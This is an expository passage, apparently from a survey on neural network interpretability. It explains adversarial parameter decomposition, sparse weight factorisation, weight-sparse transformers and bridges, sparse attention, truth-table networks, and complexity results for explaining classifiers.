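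"Interpretability in Parameter Space" tested APD on three small networks whose mechanisms were already known, and APD recovered those mechanisms with small errors. The networks were the toy model of superposition, one that computed more functions than it had neurons, and one that spread its functions over several layers.

APD would be hard to use on a large network because each component has as many weights as the network. For a model with 28 million weights, 10,000 components would contain 280 billion numbers. Gradient estimates can also miss components that can substitute for each other, as they did for the "either is enough" function.

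Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues described in June 2025, changed both parts of the method. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, so a subcomponent of a 768 by 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. A separate network predicts which subcomponents are necessary for a given input. The program then weakens the others by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same.

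Weakening subcomponents by random amounts rarely produces the most harmful combination. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained only with random ablations, an optimiser could still weaken the supposedly unneeded subcomponents in ways that made the model do worse than random guessing.

### What adversarial parameter decomposition requires

Their newer method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for such combinations during training. In the paper, dated April 2026, they look for components with four properties:

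1. The components add up to the network's weights.
2. Each input needs as few of them as possible.
3. Every subset that includes the needed components gives the same output.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

Without the requirement about subsets, a decomposition could look simpler than it is. Suppose the inputs to the identity matrix are the three directions from the toy model, d₁, d₂ and d₃, which are 120 degrees apart. We could make a piece dᵢdᵢᵀ for each direction. The piece for d₁ returns d₁ exactly, and the same holds for d₂ and d₃, so each input seems to need only one piece, whereas the axis split needs two pieces for each of d₂ and d₃. The three pieces add up to 1.5 times the identity matrix, but we can correct the total by adding a fourth piece, −0.5 times the identity, which no input needs.

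This decomposition works as long as we remove all the unneeded pieces together. If we leave the piece for d₂ on when the input is d₁ = (1, 0), the output becomes (1.25, −0.43). The pieces form a lookup table of inputs rather than parts of the matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the same method could give every training example its own component and reproduce every output without revealing anything about how the network works.

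The subset requirement also affects components that cancel. If one adds 2 to a score and another subtracts 2, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it. VPD therefore has to count both as needed.

### Causal importance and the five losses

VPD trains a causal-importance function along with the subcomponents. For each position in the text, this function gives every subcomponent a value g between 0, meaning that it can be removed, and 1, meaning that it must stay. The program then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

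m = g + (1 − g) · r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays fully on. One with g = 0.4 can have any strength from 0.4 to 1, and one with g = 0 can have any strength at all.

The subcomponents of a matrix W may not add up to it exactly, so VPD also keeps a leftover matrix, Δ = W − Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ. Its importance is always zero, which means that the model should work without it. Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

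| Loss | What it penalises | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the model's predictions when r is random | 0.5 |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the predictions when an optimiser chooses r to make them as large as possible | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | The sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, averaged over positions | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | The same sum, with each term multiplied by log₂(1 + s) | 0.0001 |
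| Leftover weights | The average squared entry of Δ | 10,000,000 |

Both reconstruction losses measure changes using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. In the frequency loss, s is the sum of gᵖ for one subcomponent over all positions in the batch.

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, two subcomponents with g = 0.5 have a total penalty of 0.5, less than the penalty of 1 for a single subcomponent with g = 1. At p = 0.4, their total penalty is about 1.52, so lowering p pushes training towards a few fully important subcomponents instead of many partly important ones.

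The frequency loss exists because a rank-one matrix can still do two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues saw subcomponents that seemed to do one job when the input pointed along their reading direction and another when it pointed the opposite way. Suppose such a subcomponent is fully important at 100 positions, and we can split it into two that are each fully important at 50. Splitting it leaves the importance loss unchanged but lowers the frequency loss, before averaging, from 100 × log₂ 101, or about 666, to 2 × 50 × log₂ 51, or about 567.

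For the adversarial loss, the optimiser adjusts r by gradient ascent, taking three steps for each training step. In a network with superposition, idle circuits add a little noise that mostly cancels. If 50 of them each add 0.01 to a score and 50 subtract 0.01, the total is zero, but an adversary could remove only the negative ones and raise the score by 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore do not want the decomposition to hold for every possible choice of r. The evaluation uses the same r for every text in a batch to make such accidents harder to exploit.

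### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They decomposed 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of the parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, but training used only about 10,000. On average, 205 had an importance above zero at any one position.

The table shows how well the model predicts text when the leftover matrices and some of the subcomponents are turned off or weakened. The last column gives the fraction of its training that the original model had completed when it had the same loss.

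| Subcomponents kept | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about an eighth of its training, so the gap between 2.94 and 2.71 is larger than it looks. The model also does better when the supposedly unneeded subcomponents are set to random strengths than when they are off, so together they still contribute something.

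An adversary can do much more damage, producing a KL divergence from the original predictions of 0.83 with 20 steps of optimisation and 40.2 with 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues list this as a limitation and do not know how much robustness an explanation needs.

The decomposition shortens the description for one position, but not necessarily for the whole model. Each subcomponent has at most 3,840 numbers, so describing one position with 205 of them takes less than 3% as many numbers as the decomposed matrices contain. All 10,000 subcomponents together contain between about 15 million and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million original weights.

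### Comparison with transcoders

To compare VPD with transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once. With each method's usual training, VPD raised the prediction loss less for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. However, VPD trains on the model's final predictions, while transcoders usually train to match the output of each layer. VPD's overall lead disappeared when the researchers trained the transcoders on final predictions too.

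The retrained transcoders had a different weakness. A transcoder in a later layer can receive either clean activations from the original model or activations that contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The table gives the increase in prediction loss for transcoders that each replace one layer.

| Method | Tested on clean activations | Tested on activations with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
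| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

A transcoder that works only when the errors match those in its training has learned to compensate for them instead of computing what the original MLP computes. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. VPD's stability is evidence that it stays closer to the original computation, though its training included many kinds of partial ablation, some similar to these tests.

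VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When the researchers increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This count is stricter than the one that gave 10,000. Transcoders used nearly all their available features at both sizes tested, about 4,000 and 32,000.

Another result suggests that VPD's subcomponents split less than transcoder features, but this evidence is weaker than it appears. Among the features of the smaller per-layer transcoders, 57% had at least two close matches in the larger ones, which suggests splitting. For VPD, the figure was only 2.7%. But a close match required a cosine similarity above 0.5, and across VPD runs with different random seeds, the best match between writing directions averaged only 0.48. Many subcomponents may therefore have had no close match.

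The low similarity between seeds also makes it harder to claim that VPD finds the network's true parts. Transcoders with their usual training were more similar across seeds, scoring 0.81 for the per-layer version and 0.61 for the cross-layer version. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

Unlike transcoders, VPD can decompose attention layers as well as MLPs. In the model's second attention layer, it found two subcomponents, active at almost every position, that together direct attention to recent words. Their weights are spread over several attention heads. Removing one of them greatly reduced attention to recent words, while most other subcomponents had little effect when removed. Analysing each head separately would have divided this behaviour into several parts.

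### Pronouns, brackets and an edit by hand

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this prediction with an attribution graph whose nodes are subcomponents. One path carries information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost" through the last attention layer. Another detects that "lost" is a verb and makes a pronoun more likely. When the researchers removed one subcomponent of the femaleness path from the original model, its top prediction changed to "his".

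The apparent size of this circuit depends on the test used to prune it. If the test only requires that all the other subcomponents can be removed at once, six are enough, and they give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the original model does. But when an adversary chooses which of the others to leave on, the probability falls below 0.0005. Pruning against an adversary leaves 150 subcomponents, which still give "her" a probability of 0.443 under attack. The six describe the main paths but leave out the parts that suppress other predictions.

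For "The prince lost," adversarial pruning leaves 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the other graph. The smaller graph for this prompt again has six. Running the princess prompt with only those six produces "his," which suggests that the model defaults to male pronouns.

The bracket example shows a computation with more steps. After `< u , v`, the model gives the closing bracket `>` a probability of 0.547. Its second attention layer moves information about the opening bracket forward as part of its general attention to recent words. That information helps the third attention layer search specifically for an opening delimiter. Removing the third layer's relevant output subcomponents lowers the probability of `>` to 0.02 and raises that of a round closing bracket from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicts a closing bracket but no longer favors the correct kind. The researchers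 describe the roles of only some of the 158 subcomponents in the pruned graph.

VPD was also used to edit the model by hand. One subcomponent is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". Replacing its writing direction with one that promotes the letter "o" produces a model that tends to turn emoticons into surprised faces.

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank additions to a matrix, to make the same change. With 10 training examples, the adapters disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, they disturbed both less than the manual edit did. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they picked a favourable task, because the model had a few subcomponents devoted almost entirely to emoticons. The edit shows that someone can use a subcomponent to make a planned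 change, but not that VPD is the best way to edit a model.

### What VPD leaves unexplained

An attribution graph shows how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular prompt, but not the function that connects them, so the graph alone is not enough to calculate the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have not yet explained the network's full computation, because that would require describing how subcomponents combine inside the MLP neurons' nonlinearities. They also lack a general measure of how simple a component is, so they use the rank limit and the frequency loss as stand-ins.

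The causal-importance function is itself a dense transformer. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. Ablations can test its outputs, but these only indicate which subcomponents are needed to process an input, not why. A larger language model would probably need a larger function, and the researchers have not yet applied VPD to a whole language model larger than this one.

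### Splitting matrices into sparse factors

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second network. A VPD subcomponent can read from every input of a matrix and write to every output. Their method, SWD, approximates each matrix W as a product AB of two matrices with few nonzero weights. Each unit between A and B then reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method minimises the average of

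‖hW − hAB‖²

over a sample of the activations h that enter the matrix, with at most K nonzero weights in A and B together. Using real activations puts the remaining error in directions that the model rarely uses. Finding the best factors is NP-hard, so the program improves A and B in turn, keeping only the allowed number of weights in each.

To extract a circuit, Yan and colleagues rank the units by a gradient estimate of their effect on a task. They test whether the top units are sufficient by replacing every other unit's activation with its average, and whether they are necessary by replacing the top units' activations instead.

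They tried SWD on single MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and in Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters. It preserved the models' predictions as well as transcoders and other strong methods did, while using less than 1% as much data. When the methods were equally accurate, SWD typically needed fewer connections to reach the same levels of sufficiency and necessity. After they fine-tuned the nonzero weights, SWD also worked with all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small replaced at once. VPD with its original objective was not accurate enough on single matrices to include in the circuit comparison, so they used a version that matches the matrix's output.

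Counting connections favours a method designed to have few, and a small circuit can still be unreadable if its inputs have no clear meaning. For the identity matrix, the axis split has four nonzero weights in A and B together, while the diagonal split has eight. A limit of four nonzero weights therefore forces SWD to use the axis split, even if every input lies along a diagonal and needs both pieces. SWD gives short descriptions in the network's existing coordinates, but it assumes that those coordinates are the right ones, and superposition is a reason to doubt this.

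### Reading Boolean formulas from the weights

In some small networks, the weights alone reveal the whole computation. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) look mainly at whether each weight is positive, negative or near zero. They divided 16 on-off inputs into eight pairs and trained a network with 16 hidden ReLU neurons and one output to recognise whether both inputs in at least one pair were on.

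The network detects each pair with a group of neurons that Adler and colleagues call a feature channel. For example, inputs 3 and 11 form a pair, and both have positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. These neurons all raise the output, and their negative biases make them respond most strongly when both inputs are on. Inputs 3 and 4 are not a pair and share only two of these neurons, 0 and 4. They also both activate neuron 3, which lowers the output and offsets the false signal. Inputs 3 and 11 largely cancel at neuron 3 because their weights to it have opposite signs.

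This pattern lets a program recover the formula without running the network. The program takes the absolute values of the first-layer weights and pairs each input with the one whose weights correlate most closely with its own. Adler and colleagues tested this on networks of several sizes, with ten random formulas for each setting. When a network had enough training data to learn its formula well, the program almost always recovered all the pairs.

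These networks provide more information than the identity matrix, which could not be split correctly from its weights alone. Each column of weights belongs to a named input, and rotating the weights would change the computation because the ReLUs act on each neuron separately. The researchers also knew that the formula consisted of pairs and designed the matching program for that case.

The trained network had 16 neurons for only eight pairs, enough to give each pair its own neuron, but it used overlapping groups of neurons instead. Adler and colleagues suggest that training is more likely to find an overlapping solution because there are far more of them.

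In another experiment, they trained networks to recognise whether any of several groups of four inputs was fully on. Networks with 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons began making errors on the training data when the number of groups reached the number of neurons. They attribute this to a limit on how many overlapping channels fit into a layer. The point at which errors began supports their explanation, but training may also have failed to find a better solution.

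Most of these results are for networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, Adler and colleagues propose splitting each layer's weight matrix into two factors. One would separate the features that the previous layer mixed, and the other would write them into the channels that the next computation uses. They have tried this only on networks with one hidden layer and either an added embedding layer or several outputs.

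## Training sparse networks instead, and linking them to dense ones

Adler and colleagues could read formulas straight from the weights because their networks were small and had named inputs. Some researchers think larger networks could also be readable if they were trained to have few connections, because they see density itself as the obstacle. One reason, given in the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, is that overlapping features in a dense network leave small "interference" weights between unrelated things. If most weights are exactly zero, a reader can be sure that few interactions remain.

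### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and usually reduced the number kept over the first half of training, down to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight could return if its next update was large enough. They also kept at least four nonzero weights for each neuron, which made it less likely to stop firing altogether.

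The model keeps one dense part, a table that predicts the next token from the current token alone, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise common token pairs.

To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a second program searches for the smallest circuit that can still do it. The program gives every neuron and channel a mask, a number that leaves the part on if it is positive and otherwise fixes the part at its average activation. Training adjusts the masks to minimise

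task loss + c × (number of parts left on),

where c sets the price of each part. A mask switches abruptly at zero and so has no useful gradient, but the program substitutes the slope of a smooth curve. It then keeps just enough parts to reach a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation.

On average, the circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Disabling only a circuit's parts badly damaged the sparse model's performance, so those parts were necessary as well as sufficient. Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and improved the predictions.

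*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison on three tasks using simple English stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, but the result was weaker on the third. Drori also found that the pruning program can produce a small circuit for something the model doesn't do. Drori used it to find a circuit that would follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when" where the sentence needed a pronoun. About 30 parts were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she" correctly. Drori set disabled parts to zero instead of to their averages, which usually gives smaller circuits and may make them less faithful. Even so, a small circuit is weak evidence unless someone checks how it works.

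### Closing strings and counting brackets

Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day on each. The clearest one decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a neuron or a channel that a layer reads or writes. It works in three steps:

1. The first MLP layer computes two numbers for each token. One is positive on either kind of opening quotation mark. The other is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
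2. An attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second number to the last token, where its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The two neurons and two attention channels that do this have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think it might therefore be possible to find such a circuit without knowing the task in advance.

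Their description is slightly simplified because it treats the last token's query, the vector that helps determine which tokens the head attends to, as constant. Holding the query constant on all code raised the model's loss by 0.000026, about 18% of the increase from setting the query to zero.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A detector responds to each opening bracket, and an attention head averages the detector's output over all the text so far. A second head activates if the average is high enough, and the model then predicts two brackets.

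This method should fail on long lists. Suppose the detector is 1 on opening brackets and 0 elsewhere, and the second head's threshold is 0.07. A nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens has an average of 0.1, while a flat list with one has an average of 0.05. If the nested list has the same two brackets in 40 tokens, its average is also 0.05, and the model should incorrectly classify it as flat.

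Gao and colleagues observed this failure in the full model, not only in the pruned circuit. They also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. These results support the explanation more strongly than the circuit's size does, because they come from inputs unlike those used for pruning. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they may count brackets the same way, although other counting methods could also get worse as lists grow.

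The simplified diagram of this circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 connections, but the six channels in the explanation have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts the researchers omitted have another 1,217. The researchers removed some parts that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate. They say this circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task.

A neuron with few inputs can also be more complicated than an on-off rule. Some parts of the bracket circuit have three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside one list, and inside two. When Gao and colleagues replaced every part of their circuits with a two-level switch, the circuits from sparser models of the same size generally performed worse. A reader may therefore still need to know how strongly each of a neuron's few inputs is active.

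### The cost of sparse weights

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. One reason is that graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Gao and colleagues estimate that an H100 processor can do about 989 trillion operations a second with its block-multiplying circuits and about 60 trillion with its other circuits. Training is also inefficient because it computes updates for weights that will return to zero and because many neurons stop firing.

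In their announcement, Gao and colleagues call it unlikely that anyone will ever use this method to train frontier models directly. They also had trouble keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes cost and scaling as unsolved problems.

The researchers propose two ways around the large amount of computing that sparse models need. They could build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, released in 2020, and look for the same patterns in larger dense models. Or they could train a sparse model on only one important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, and link it to the dense model they want to understand.

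### Bridges to an existing dense model

A bridge translates between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse one. Gao and colleagues put one before every attention and MLP layer. At each point i, an encoder fᵢ turns the dense model's activations hᵢ into sparse-model activations, and a decoder gᵢ translates the sparse model's activations sᵢ back. The sparse model and the bridges train together, using the usual prediction loss and three others:

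- The translation loss penalises the normalised squared difference between fᵢ(hᵢ) and sᵢ, and between gᵢ(sᵢ) and hᵢ.
- The dense-to-sparse loss runs the dense model up to point i, translates its activations, and finishes the computation in the sparse model. It penalises any difference from the dense model's own predictions, measured by KL divergence.
- The sparse-to-dense loss does the same in the opposite direction.

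Ideally, any mixture of layers from the two models would give the same predictions. A four-layer model has four attention layers and four MLP layers, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible mixtures. The losses cover only mixtures that switch between models once.

Gao and colleagues tested bridges on two tasks with a four-layer dense model. In the first, they gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type to indicate a single mark, then used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the second task, they changed a channel that distinguishes `while True`, which needs a colon, from `return True`, which doesn't. The dense model became more likely to add a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

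This evidence is preliminary, as the researchers acknowledge. It shows that a channel in the sparse model corresponds to a direction in the dense model that affects the answer, but not that the dense model computes the type of quotation mark with the same two neurons and one attention head. Gao and colleagues also point out that a bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder (SAE), with the sparse model's activations as its features. A bridge could therefore misrepresent the dense model in some of the same ways as other SAEs. Yan and colleagues compute sparse factors without a second model, but these are also only approximate.

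### Explaining one weight at a time

If sparse training separates a network's functions, even a single weight might have a recognisable use. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) tested this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one MLP weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most. A language model then reads these passages and writes up to 100 short programs, each a guess about when the weight matters. One successful guess was that a weight matters on the words "import" and "from."

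To score a guess, the researchers restore the removed weight only where the guess applies, and then only where it doesn't. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the guess applies reduces that increase to 0.0001, this recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else reduces the increase only to 0.0009, that recovers 10%. The score is the lower of the first percentage and 100% minus the second, so here it is 90%. A guess passes if it scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half the text.

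The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column requires a reliably high average over ten further samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the guesses | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
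| Pythia-70m, a dense model, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the guesses, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

About 85% of the nonzero weights in even the best model failed the strictest test. Some of these weights may follow rules that the guesses couldn't express, since most guesses used only a word and its immediate neighbours. The test also checks only when a weight matters, not what it does. Dense models' low pass rates don't rule out readable groups of weights, such as the components that VPD looks for, because a dense model can spread one function over many weights that each have little effect.

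### Sparse activations and sparse attention

Training with sparse activations may also produce readable neurons, even when the weights are dense. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. GPT-4o-mini then described 100 of the model's neurons from example texts and used the descriptions to predict whether each neuron would be active on other texts. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model that predicted the stories equally well and 66.7% for a dense model with equally wide layers. Guessing would score 50%.

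The researchers also looked for circuits behind the model's predictions on 15 prompts. For 14 of them, 50 or fewer neurons reproduced at least 95% of the probability of the predicted word, and the median was 12 neurons. Each circuit explains a single prompt, whereas Gao and colleagues look for one circuit that works on every example of a task.

This result contrasts with Bricken and colleagues' earlier experiments, in which neurons still responded to unrelated things even when only a few could be active at once. The wider layers and simpler text may explain the difference. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's MLP neurons are already as sparse a set of features as an SAE's. If that holds for many models, there is less reason to train sparse models from scratch.

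Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, took a cheaper approach by modifying models that were already trained. They made attention sparse but left the weights dense. Ordinary attention gives every earlier token at least a small weight. Their version adds a gate between each pair of tokens, which opens with probability σ(q·k), where q is one token's query, k is the other's key, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in soft decision trees. A closed gate blocks the connection completely. Further training minimises

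expected number of open gates + λ × (prediction loss − τ),

where τ is the highest loss the researchers will accept. When the loss is below τ, λ falls and training closes more gates. When the loss is above τ, λ rises and training concentrates on prediction.

In GPT-2, only 0.22% of the possible attention connections stayed open, and the target loss was 3.50, compared with 3.48 for the original. In OLMo-7B, 0.44% stayed open, and the target loss was 2.29, compared with 2.25. Explaining 90% of GPT-2's behaviour on a letter-copying task took 9 attention heads in the sparse version and 61 in the original. Across several tasks and both models, explaining the sparse versions took 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention connections.

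Sparse attention also helps with attribution graphs, which don't explain why a head attends to a particular token. To account for 90% of one feature's influence on another, Draye and colleagues needed 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs (connections between two tokens within one head) in the sparse GPT-2 than in the original. Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. These figures come from only ten graphs, and the researchers didn't have the resources to train cross-layer transcoders for OLMo-7B. The graphs also describe the sparse GPT-2, which has a loss close to the original's but may have learned a different way to reach the same predictions.

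### Networks built from small truth tables

A network trained on tabular data can be sparse enough to translate completely into rules. LogicNets, described earlier, limited each neuron's inputs during training so that its truth table would fit on a chip. *TT-SPARSE* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, ICML 2026) uses the same kind of limit to make the rules readable.

Each neuron in TT-Sparse reads only k inputs, all of them on-off features. The lending neuron could be one of these neurons, with k = 3. To choose the inputs, the program gives each candidate a score and uses the k highest. But this choice is all or nothing, so an unselected input would normally have no gradient and its score could never rise. For the backward pass, the program therefore replaces the choice with

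πᵢ = σ(sᵢ/τ + c),

where sᵢ is an input's score, τ controls how sharp the choice is, and c makes all the πᵢ add up to k. With k = 2, τ = 1 and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the values are about 0.82, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.18. The network uses only the first two inputs to make its prediction, but training can still raise the score of the third.

After training, the program removes weak connections and translates each neuron into a rule:

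1. It runs the neuron on all 2ᵏ combinations of its inputs.
2. It marks combinations that never occurred in the training data as don't-cares, as Li and colleagues did.
3. It uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for simplifying logic, to find the shortest equivalent rule.

The final prediction is a weighted sum of these rules and the original features, so the whole model becomes a scorecard. Soegeng and colleagues call the translation exact, but because of the don't-cares, this is guaranteed only for combinations in the training data.

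The researchers compared TT-Sparse with other readable models on 28 datasets. TT-Sparse had the best average rank on the 14 datasets with two classes and on the 7 with more than two. On the 7 that required predicting a number, RuleFit ranked slightly higher. TT-Sparse also did slightly better than TabM, an unreadable neural network, at predicting heart disease. TabM was much better on some other datasets, including "bike," where it explained 95% of the variance and TT-Sparse explained 70%.

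Some of the rule sets are long. Soegeng and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can't follow rule sets with more than 50 individual conditions. Only 8 of the 28 models in their results average fewer than 50.

They also tested whether sparsity has to be part of training. In one comparison, they trained a fully connected layer with a penalty on its weights, then pruned it until they could extract rules. The table shows AUC for the first three datasets (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) and the share of variance explained for the last.

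| Dataset | TT-Sparse: score | Conditions | Dense layer, pruned later: score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.931 | 11 | 0.902 | 155 |
| Diabetes | 0.829 | 7 | 0.676 | 17 |
| Yeast | 0.826 | 110 | 0.798 | 96 |
| Abalone | 0.512 | 61 | 0.152 | 3 |

TT-Sparse had the higher score on all four datasets, though its rules were not always shorter. This supports limiting inputs from the start rather than removing them later, at least for small networks that must be converted into rules. All three researchers disclose in the paper that they are affiliated with Implicant, a company whose main product uses TT-Sparse. Their code is public, so others can check the results.

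Another approach evolves the connections. NEAT, an older genetic algorithm, starts with the inputs connected directly to the output. It adds neurons and connections by random mutation, combines successful networks and discards the weakest. It also finds the weights by mutation, which is slow. *PROPNEAT* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2024) arranges each evolved network into layers, with zeros for the missing connections, so that a graphics processor can train the weights by backpropagation.

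On 58 datasets with two classes, PropNEAT ranked second, behind random forests, which combine many decision trees. The same networks ranked lower when their missing connections were filled in and they were retrained, so the extra connections brought no clear benefit. However, PropNEAT was not significantly better than logistic regression, a weighted sum that has no hidden neurons to explain.

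## Do trained networks reach the worst case?

Training a sparse network takes far more compute than training a dense one, and the extra compute is easier to justify if dense networks are as hard to explain as the exponential counts suggest. But those counts describe the worst case, as do the proofs that many questions about networks are hard to answer by any method, and a trained network may be far from it.

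### What "hard" means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². For n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. A problem counts as tractable if a polynomial-time algorithm solves every case of it. Other terms describe problems that seem to have no such algorithm, or only a restricted one:

- A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly. "Can changing at most three facts reverse this decision?" is in NP because the three facts are the proof. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and an NP-complete problem is both NP-hard and in NP.
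- A problem is in co-NP if every "no" has a short proof. "Does this rule hold for every input?" is in co-NP because one counterexample proves that it doesn't. The co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class.
- A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the exponential part of the running time depends only on one chosen quantity, which may be small in practice. An algorithm that takes 2ᵏ × n steps can handle n = 1,000,000 if k is 10, but not if k is 100.

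Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete or co-NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe that none exists.

### Questions about one decision

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how hard it is to answer four questions about classifiers with binary inputs. Their "flowcharts", which include decision trees, can merge branches but never check the same input twice on one path.

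| Question | Flowchart | Single neuron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse the answer? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs guarantee the answer? | Polynomial | Polynomial | co-NP-complete |
| Do any k inputs guarantee the answer? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest give a "yes"? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

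A #P-complete problem requires counting solutions, which is usually harder than deciding whether one exists. Most researchers believe that no program could solve Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems efficiently, even if it got instant answers to every NP problem.

Questions about a single neuron are easy to answer even when its list of rules is exponentially long. Suppose we want the fewest changes that would reverse the decision for the lending applicant with income, savings and no missed payment, whose total is 2.5. Losing the income would lower the total by 2, losing the savings by 1, and missing a payment by 2. No single change brings the total below zero, but the two largest together bring it to −1.5, so reversing the decision takes two changes. Sorting the inputs by their effect finds the fewest changes just as reliably for 1,000 inputs.

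Barceló and colleagues call one kind of model more interpretable than another if such questions are easier to answer for it. By that standard, flowcharts are more interpretable than networks on all four questions. But neither flowcharts nor single neurons are more interpretable than the other overall, and finding the shortest guarantee is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people usually consider readable. The researchers do not claim that their definition is the right one.

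### Where the hardness comes from

Suppose a museum has rooms A, B, C and D, with corridors A–B, A–C, A–D and B–C. A guard in a room can watch every corridor that leads to it. The vertex cover problem is to find the fewest guards who can watch every corridor. Deciding whether k guards are enough is NP-complete.

A small network can encode this problem. It has one input for each room, which is 1 if the room has a guard, and one hidden neuron for each corridor, such as

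h_AB = max(0, 1 − x_A − x_B).

This neuron outputs 1 if nobody is watching the corridor and 0 otherwise. The output neuron outputs "yes" if 0.5 − (h_AB + h_AC + h_AD + h_BC) is positive.

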